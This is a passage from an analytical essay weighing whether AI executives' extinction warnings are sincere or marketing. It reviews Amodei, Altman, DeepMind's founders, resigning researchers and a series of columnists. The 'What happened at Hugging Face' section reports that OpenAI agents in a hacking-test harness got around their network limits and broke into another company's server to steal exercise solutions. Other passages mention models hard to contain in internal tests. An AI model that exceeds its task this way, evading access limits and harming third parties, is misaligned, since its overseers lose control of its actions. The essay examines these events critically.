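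Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. Amodei called this a "very strangely written AI". He said the machine would need a detailed model of what makes people happy to get them to smile, and he found it odd that anyone would give such a machine a crude goal. He also suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would break down first because they had misunderstood it. Amodei opposes Yudkowsky in six of the twelve disagreements listed in MIRI's summary (2014).

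Still, Amodei took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years if anyone shut the AI off. Amodei answered that people should shut it off anyway, because they would need very high confidence in its values and honesty to believe it. So Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing extinction by AI when he had no job in the industry and nothing to gain, but Amodei wasn't yet warning anyone about it.

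By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI and took the danger more seriously. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. He thought people should take this seriously "as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought AI would probably destroy humanity, and said the most probable outcome was maybe that things would turn out "totally fine". He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

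Amodei also complained to Wiblin that other machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, and said he wanted research that "doesn't prey on these fears". A future executive trying to create a scare would hardly have said that. He added that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, though nine years later he asked the whole industry to do so.

Amodei had something to gain in 2017, though not much. OpenAI was a nonprofit with about 55 staff, and talk of safety suited its main donors, Musk, Altman and Moskovitz. The interview's page also invited listeners to apply for jobs on the safety team. Amodei said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", since AGI might change what money meant, though this was easier to say before he had a company.

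Private conduct is better evidence. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report that in 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on averting a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. The proposal closely resembles the later steps of Amodei's September 2026 plan, in which companies agree on limits and governments then bring in other countries. It is unlikely to have been preparation for selling shares in Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021.

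### Altman and the founders of DeepMind

Altman's early warning was much blunter. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he was running Y Combinator, which invests in young startups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine wouldn't have to be evil, he wrote, and might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as we wash bacteria off our hands without wishing them ill. He thought the technology was probably still some way off, and that people might not be able to survive it.

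In his second post, Altman called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI, eight years before he asked the Senate for licenses. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* reproduces both posts and notes that they predate OpenAI. This timing counts against the idea that he invented the request to protect ChatGPT. But he also hoped that regulation would slow down bad developers and speed up good ones, and by the end of 2015 he was running a laboratory that he would have counted among the good ones.

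Altman also had a possible backer in Musk, whom he emailed in May 2015 to propose the project that became OpenAI. Musk had already called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million to study the danger, according to *What is superintelligence?* (2016), Alexander's introduction to the subject. A cynic could read Altman's post as the start of a pitch to Musk, but a simpler explanation for the similar wording is that people in Silicon Valley had been reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Altman recommended in the post. Either way, Altman had noticed the commercial possibilities by that June, when he told an audience that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

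Legg has the clearest record at DeepMind. Alexander notes in another essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, that Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before the company existed. The subject was unlikely to impress an academic employer at the time. In 2009, a year before he founded DeepMind, Legg gave a lecture on machines that people could not control. His best-known warning, that AI was "the number one risk for this century", dates from 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and needed investors.

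There is less evidence about Hassabis. He gave Musk the warning at the rocket factory in 2012, when DeepMind was living on investors' money and Musk had plenty to invest. The founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google set up an ethics board for AI. The condition earned them nothing and might have annoyed Google, so it is some evidence that they meant what they said, though it required little of Google.

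### How much an early warning is worth

In the earlier calculation, 140 executives warned the public, and 80 of them, or 57 percent, were sincere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 percent of the sincere executives had also warned before they had a company, but only 5 percent of the 60 insincere ones had, because they had little reason to at that point. That makes 24 sincere early warners and 3 insincere ones. Learning that an executive warned early therefore raises the chance that he is sincere from 57 percent to 89 percent.

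Of the 113 executives in this example who didn't warn early, 56 are sincere, or about 50 percent. An executive's silence in 2013 therefore lowers the chance that he is sincere only a little, because most of the sincere executives gave no warning until they had a company.

The result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. A founder who needs investors has a reason to warn before he has any product, particularly if the most likely investor is afraid of AI. The table shows how the result changes as more insincere people warn early, with the sincere share held at 30 percent.

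| Insincere executives who warned early | Early warners who are sincere | Others who are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 50% |
| 15% | 73% | 52% |
| 30% | 57% | 57% |

Legg's lecture and Amodei's interview belong near the top row. Altman's post, written three months before he approached Musk, belongs lower, perhaps in the middle. It is still some evidence that he believed what he wrote, unless people looking for money were as likely to write such things as people who believed them.

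The calculation also doesn't account for how the early warnings were found. Alexander and others searched the past remarks of a few famous men, and anyone who has blogged and given interviews for years has probably said something alarming. A fair count would include early remarks that were reassuring, like much of what Amodei said to Yudkowsky. Early warnings are evidence of what the speakers believed at the time, and those beliefs may have changed. Altman could have been sincere in 2015 and stopped worrying by 2023, or started worrying again in 2026.

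### The executives who don't warn

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if extinction warnings were good for business, the heads of the biggest technology companies should have been issuing them. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all of them had done extremely well since the launch of ChatGPT. Musk was the only current head of one who had explicitly issued such a warning. The other warnings came mainly from the heads of the specialist laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

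Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a reporter that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Sundar Pichai of Google did say that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but the broadcaster presented the remark as about fake images.

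This is evidence against the view that fear sells AI in general, since Microsoft and Nvidia had more AI to sell than anybody. It is weaker evidence against the view that fear sells startups, because a new company with one product needs attention, while a giant has a lot to lose if politicians become alarmed. For example, Lovely cites a report that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

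Lovely also found that the founders who had warned of extinction sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction, and the next month Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI might turn out, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors and regulators, and guessed that the founders' statements from a decade earlier were close to their real views. One reader replied that Altman's record looked just like that of someone who talked up the risk to get funding and dropped the subject when safety got in the way of profit.

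Both readings fit Altman's statements up to 2025. The second doesn't easily explain why he endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, when OpenAI could raise tens of billions of dollars without mentioning extinction. But even if he is sincere, he has mostly given these warnings when it was convenient for him.

### Leaving at a cost

Employees who resign and give up money are more credible than executives who make speeches. An employee who was only pretending to be afraid would have no reason to give up a large sum, and those who leave usually criticize the company, which is bad advertising for it.

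Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not take back shares they had already earned, so he seems to have avoided the loss, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. He later founded a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Alexander, who tells this story in his essay, is sympathetic to Kokotajlo and worked with him on the scenario *AI 2027*.

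Coxon's sacrifice was probably larger. Mills (2026) interviewed him for Axios the day after he resigned and reported in *Scoop* that he had given up his equity to leave. It would have vested, or become his to keep, two months later, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That would have been in early November, about ten days before Anthropic went public. The company had already announced that it was preparing a sale, so he must have known roughly what he was giving up. Alexander guesses it was worth millions.

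Some people nevertheless accused the former employees of being paid to give their warnings. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Coxon's post, accounts on X described people who warn about AI as part of a paid influence campaign. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation were promoting the accusation for reasons of their own, but conceded that well-funded groups do work to publicize AI risk. That funding matters here because it can reduce what someone loses by quitting. A sacrifice should be measured by what someone gives up minus what he can expect afterwards, which may include a salary, an audience and a cause. Coxon's net loss was still probably large, since few nonprofits can match shares in a company heading for a trillion-dollar listing.

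These resignations are evidence of what the people who resigned believe, not of what Amodei or Altman believes, and the most frightened employees are the most likely to leave. Staying doesn't show that someone is pretending to be worried, either. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argued against the idea that worried employees and companies must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". If governments can't agree on a pause, he argued, the best remaining hope is for careful companies to be well ahead and to use their lead for safety research before releasing anything superintelligent. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to keep working, however frightened they are.

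Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagreed with Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that people who learn that the builders sincerely expect disaster may well ask whether this is "some kind of death cult". He thought Alexander's careful plan was much the same in practice as the jingoistic one, since in both the good side races ahead because it is the good side. Buterin objects to what the builders do, but he doesn't doubt that many of them expect disaster.

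On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job.

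Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose account is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the episode reveals little about the warnings. If the researchers' account is accurate, the episode suggests that a company can welcome general talk of danger from its chief executive and still dislike specific information reaching people who might act on it. That is what one would expect if the warnings were marketing, because vague fear makes the product sound powerful and a particular defect doesn't.

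Employees who stayed have also talked to reporters. The Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, said that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Employees give up less by speaking anonymously than by resigning, but those who own shares in their company gain nothing by telling a reporter that its best product may be unfit to sell.

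### Karpf's reply

Most of this makes it harder to maintain that the fear is an act. Two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings weren't just marketing hype, because "these guys do believe what they are saying". But he added that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them." He argued that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, and he compared its place in Silicon Valley with that of Scientology in Hollywood. In his view, its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions, which makes them ideologues rather than impartial experts.

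The argument that executives picked up their fears from friends is a much stronger reply to Alexander than more accusations about motive, and his own evidence supports it. He cites the 2013 meeting to show that Amodei cared about the subject before he had a company. Yudkowsky hosted the meeting, and MIRI described Amodei and the other guests as members of the effective altruism community. If an executive's fears are old, he is less likely to have invented them for money and more likely to have got them from his friends.

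The transcript doesn't read much like an indoctrination, though. Amodei spent most of the day telling Yudkowsky that he was wrong, and four years later he still rejected MIRI's view that disaster was the default. He became more alarmed as AI improved, as one would expect of somebody responding to evidence, although his company was also growing for part of that time. Karpf also claims that the rationalists don't believe governments should regulate their industry, but Altman asked governments to do so in 2015, and Amodei has since asked Congress for a law. A belief can be true wherever it came from, so a critic who has traced its origin still has to answer the arguments for it.

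Alexander's defense also leaves out Karpf's point that the warnings produce "yet another cycle of marketing hype" whether or not anyone intends it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes a post by Coxon, who gave up his shares to tell the world "do not underestimate the power of this technology". That line works as advertising for Anthropic, even though Coxon was trying to stop it.

Belief can also help a business in slower ways. Scientists who think AI may decide the fate of humanity will work long hours on it, and some will choose an employer who seems to share their fear. Donors and investors with the same worry will fund the work. So the industry could easily end up led by sincere people whose statements help their companies, without anyone having planned it.

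## How the columnists' claims held up

In June 2023, Parmy Olson called vague talk of world-destroying AI a marketing ploy, and in April 2026 she wrote that the strategy had "worked brilliantly". But on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, she treated the danger as a reason to stop and complained that he hadn't gone far enough. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, a Bloomberg column that Newsday also ran, Olson (2026) argued that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially its work on recursive self-improvement.

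### Olson's case for stopping

Olson's main reason was what AI agents had already done. Researchers who work on recursive self-improvement say they can do it in a "sandbox", a closed computing environment that keeps a model off the wider internet. Olson replied that models had escaped before, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that got out of a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face. She expected more powerful agents to deceive people more and to be harder to monitor. She wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had made this worse in the past year by hiding details of how their models process information, to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei conceded in his essay that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models.

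Given all that, she found his plan thin. His most concrete proposal was to place outside auditors inside the companies, which she thought would only postpone the decision. An auditor can report that a company is breaking its safety rules, but if nobody knows how to make self-improving AI safe, there are no adequate rules to check.

Olson gave two examples of people giving up dangerous work. In 1974 leading biologists called a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed not to enrich uranium. Both show that restraint is possible, but Olson wants Amodei's company to stop while its competitors carry on. The biologists stopped together and resumed under safety rules the following year, and the Emirates gave up enrichment in an agreement that brought them American nuclear technology. AI companies' standard reply is that stopping alone would hand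 the lead to somebody less careful.

She also argued that Anthropic could afford to stop. Many businesses would rather have small, cheap models than a superintelligence, and OpenAI had cut the price of its smaller Luna model by 80 percent in July as corporate customers watched their spending. Much of the money still to be made would come from installing the technology of the last two years, so Anthropic could do very well in "the more boring role of IT provider". But the price cut also suggests a problem with this argument, because prices for older models fall fast and a company that stopped improving its models might soon be selling something its rivals offered for almost nothing.

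This commercial argument weakens her earlier columns. In 2023 she imagined a buyer who hears that AI might end the human race and concludes that it must be good for business. If most corporate customers want something cheap that fits into their existing work, few are likely to reason that way.

Olson repeated part of the earlier accusation. She noted that Amodei had used his television interviews to repeat Coxon's point that Anthropic was the safest company to build the technology, which is the kind of sales pitch Noah Smith described. She also mentioned his "tendency to exaggerate", citing his prediction of a white-collar bloodbath, but in the same sentence she called his forecast about swarms of agents alarming. In 2023 she had asked why people who fear AI would build it, and now she demanded that they stop. But she explained their behavior differently, attributing it to "naivety or hubris"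 and to a belief, common in Silicon Valley, that superintelligence is inevitable and the good guys must get there first.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* reached much the same conclusion from the left. It left open whether AI would cause extinction and asked why private companies should have so much power over the future.

### Restating the charge after Coxon

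Other writers repeated the old charges after Coxon's resignation, including Mark O'Connell, an Irish author who spent time with people hoping to merge with machines for his 2017 book *To Be a Machine*. In *For 10 years, I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, an Irish Times column of 19 September, O'Connell (2026) wrote that apocalyptic ideas feed a "viciously recursive" hype cycle and serve the industry's desire for investment capital. He has long taken AI seriously. In *Mark O’Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), an interview with The Millions, he said he believed AI would come and would displace huge numbers of workers.

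The same newspaper had already explained a much more optimistic message this way. The Irish Times' *AI is already a focus of endless delusion* (2025) quoted Altman imagining a world that cures all diseases, and said it made sense that he and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin would talk up such a technology. If promises of health also attract investment, executives can raise money without mentioning extinction.

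The charge also came from the right. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* compared Anthropic to a Taco Bell that launches a burrito by explaining how it will demolish your intestines. Smith had used a similar comparison, his cursed microwave, to argue that nobody sells things this way, but the Daily Wire column concluded that the companies were manipulating the public to get more regulation.

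In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune, Stephen Messer (2026) wrote that extinction was not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something." He predicted "the most magical age in human history" instead. Messer co-founded a company that sells AI software to sales departments, so he also has a commercial interest in how people see AI.

### From pretence to convenience

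Several of the writers who repeated the charge that autumn no longer accused anyone of pretending. Philip Ball, a British science writer, thought Coxon had left Anthropic out of real worry and Hubinger had spoken in good faith. Ball (2026) still argued, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published by the New World, that such alarm might become "a kind of salesmanship". He also cited Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks existential claims can be a smokescreen for present dangers, intentionally or not. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child sexual abuse images among those dangers.

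Richard Seymour, a Marxist writer based in London, likewise didn't doubt the Anthropic researchers' good faith. His 2026 Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, which the website Africa Is a Country reprinted as *The extinction pitch*, still called their warnings criti-hype. He wrote that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" the companies' valuations, and put Anthropic's at $965 billion. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than Olson's in April, since something that doesn't hurt a company doesn't necessarily help it.

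In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote that whatever executives believed, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because schools were starting to ban AI and people of different politics were uniting against data centers.

The timing is weak evidence for the columnists' claims. Coxon started that week's news, and he had just given up his shares. Amodei and Altman were responding to a scandal about their own companies, and Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen. It is also unclear whether fear of extinction draws people away from the campaigns she supports. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) said flatly that AI would not exterminate the human race, but thought the idea might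 help fuel the movement against big technology companies. Later in September he was gloomier, and wrote that the extinction story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to profit.

A day after the hopeful column, Merchant (2026) spoke with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on a podcast, *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*. He still wondered how much of the alarm was "doom marketing", but said another pressing issue was why the companies were still building AI if they saw even an outside chance of killing everyone. In 2023 he had told readers that the AI companies wanted them to be afraid, but by 2026 he was willing to discuss what would follow if the executives meant their warnings.

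Not everyone on the left thought the warnings were a diversion. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which the journalist Garrison Lovely treated AI's existential risks as real and argued that managing them would mean taking on the concentrated power of the industry. A reader can therefore accept everything Lennard says about the industry's power and still worry about extinction.

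Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, took a middle position in October. Coxon had insisted that his post was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replied that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some of your work emails. He thought the hand-wringing was part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

This argument fits people like Coxon much better than the older columns do, because it doesn't require them to be lying. It is also harder to refute. If a warning can be marketing without being meant that way, then resignations, private emails and decisions to give up shares can't be evidence against the charge. Only the behavior of buyers and investors could be, and nobody has shown that extinction warnings made them pay more.

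### Who set the story going

In October, Ball's Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines, and had cultivated a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thought the technology companies had been so successful that they now seemed to believe the myth themselves. He also thought broadcasters were part of the problem. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* could only say "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

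Ball was right that interviewers asked too little. They should have asked Hubinger how he reached his figure of more than 10 percent. But the essay's subheading says that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story, and Ball's own history doesn't support this. He names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, none of whom ran a company that sold AI. People outside the industry told the story first, though the industry did a great deal to spread it.

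Ball also described Coxon as a junior researcher. Marcus rejected the claim that AI might kill everyone by 2030, but he thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus said Coxon was in a position to report what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of his other claims were speculation outside his expertise.

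### What happened at Hugging Face

Nearly all of these columns mention the attack on Hugging Face, but the writers disagree about what it means. Seymour describes it in some detail. In July, Hugging Face reported that an intruder had got into its internal datasets, and OpenAI soon admitted that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had loosened their usual refusals so that they would attempt the exercises. The models ran inside a harness, software that lets a language model issue commands to a computer. They inferred that a server at Hugging Face held the solutions, got around the limits on their network access, and broke in.

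Seymour concluded that the models "did what they were instructed to do" and that "nothing went rogue." Ball made a similar point by citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place." She said the company had switched off the safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

The columnists are right to blame OpenAI. Ball's best argument is about the language people used afterwards, which makes it easy to forget who built and released the agents. Amodei discussed them as though they were a natural phenomenon like a virus, and a report that OpenAI commissioned described agents acting as "coordinators" and "recruiters". Kenan Malik's 2023 warning against blaming machines for human decisions applies here.

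But the models went beyond their instructions. OpenAI asked for solutions to the exercises, and the models used the skills being tested to get them in a way that nobody had asked for and that harmed another company.

Ball also wrote that the operators could have switched the AI off at any time, "had they been paying attention". But people who worry about losing control mostly imagine agents doing something harmful while nobody is watching, and the incident was a small example of this.

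Seymour's deeper objection is that a language model, which he compares to a thermostat, has no goals. Researchers may find it convenient to say that a model wants something, because this predicts its behavior, but he thinks the real purposes belong to its designers. In his account, the extinction argument starts from this convenient description but then treats the goals as real causes that give rise to further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

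Whether a model wants anything is a hard philosophical question, but the danger doesn't depend on the answer. A guided missile follows its target without having desires. The extinction argument depends on whether a system given one task will take further steps that people didn't choose because those steps help. At Hugging Face the models did that, first by getting around the network limits and then by breaking into a server. But they showed no sign of wanting to survive or gain power, and stealing the answers to a test is far from killing everyone. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he offered the Hugging Face attack. Ball reasonably thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had.

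### Claims about what AI can do

Some of the columnists' claims concern the technology itself, and later models can test them. The table lists the clearest.

| Claim | Writer and date | What happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have "negligible understanding of the real world" | Malik, March 2024 | Models found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and planned and carried out a break-in | Wrong about later models |
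| GPT-5 was a bust | Michael Hiltzik, August 2025 | AI agents from the same company solved a Millennium Prize problem 13 months later | Partly fair to the product, wrong about the trend |
| A language model's goals can't be real causes | Seymour, September 2026 | OpenAI's models took harmful steps that nobody had assigned to them | Disputed, and the danger doesn't depend on it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence | Newport, September 2026 | Neither has built it | Open |
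| AI will not exterminate humanity | Merchant, September 2026 | It hasn't | Open |

Malik might reply that he meant understanding in a stricter sense, and that a machine can solve a problem without grasping what it means. Test scores couldn't settle that. But he used the claim to argue that fears of powerful AI were fantasies, and that argument depends on what the models can do. A program that can work out where someone keeps the answers to a test, and how to get them, can model its surroundings well enough to be dangerous.

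Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Hiltzik, the business columnist of the Los Angeles Times, complained that it still made laughable mistakes and was no better at mathematics than earlier models. He thought the release had ended the belief that AI was advancing toward superhuman intelligence. His column was partly fair as a review of the launch, because many users disliked the new model and OpenAI quickly gave paying customers the old one back.

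The view that GPT-5 showed the technology had stalled was badly wrong about the field, and there was already evidence against it. In July 2025 OpenAI had announced that an unreleased experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Companies design mass-market products to be cheap enough to run for hundreds of millions of people, so a disappointing launch is weak evidence about their best research. Mythos and OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem would both have surprised anyone who held that view.

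Newport's claim is more careful than Hiltzik's because it concerns a system that doesn't exist yet. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport wrote that "we have no idea how to create such machines." Progress since 2024 makes that harder to say with confidence, but a model that proves theorems and breaks into servers isn't a superintelligence beyond human control, so Newport hasn't been refuted. Merchant's prediction is also hard to refute, because nobody would be left to show that it was wrong.

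The subheading of Ball's September column says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. He is right about some of them, including OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. But the researchers in Katja Grace's 2023 survey erred in the other direction, expecting AI to take far longer than it did to solve a problem like the one on fluid flow.

Merchant expected in 2023 that most of the money would come from businesses rather than monthly subscribers. The opposite happened at first at OpenAI, whose chief financial officer said in October 2024 that consumers supplied about three-quarters of its revenue. Merchant's prediction fits Anthropic much better, since it mainly sells to businesses.

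### Claims about motive

New capabilities make Altman's and Amodei's warnings more plausible, but none of these results shows why they warned the public or whether they were honest.

The models' progress weakened Malik's 2024 column more than Olson's because his claim about the companies' motive relied partly on his claim about the danger. He argued that fear was a cover for secrecy partly on the ground that there was little to fear, and that reasoning failed once the models became dangerous to computer systems. In April 2026, Olson called the evidence about Mythos unsettling and still accused the companies of using alarm to sell, so her charge did not depend on the models being harmless.

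The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. It said the timing was "not coincidental" and called the essay "a pitch deck too". But the Wall Street Journal had reported in early January, before the essay came out, that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $350 billion. The $30 billion of new money brings that to $380 billion, so investors had apparently settled on the price before they could read the essay. Amodei may still have written it with investors in mind, but it doesn't seem to have raised what they paid.

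Paid advertising also shows what companies think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes show AI organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. Anthropic's July 2026 advertisement, which hinted that AI might kill us all, looks like an exception. If the companies thought fear of extinction persuaded customers, their advertisements would probably use it far more often.

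In May 2023, John Naughton guessed that Altman wanted licensing either to protect OpenAI's lead or to rein in an industry out of control. Neither guess explains why Altman later turned against licensing. He seems to have wanted different things from government at different times, which a single lasting motive, of the kind some columns assign him, has trouble explaining.
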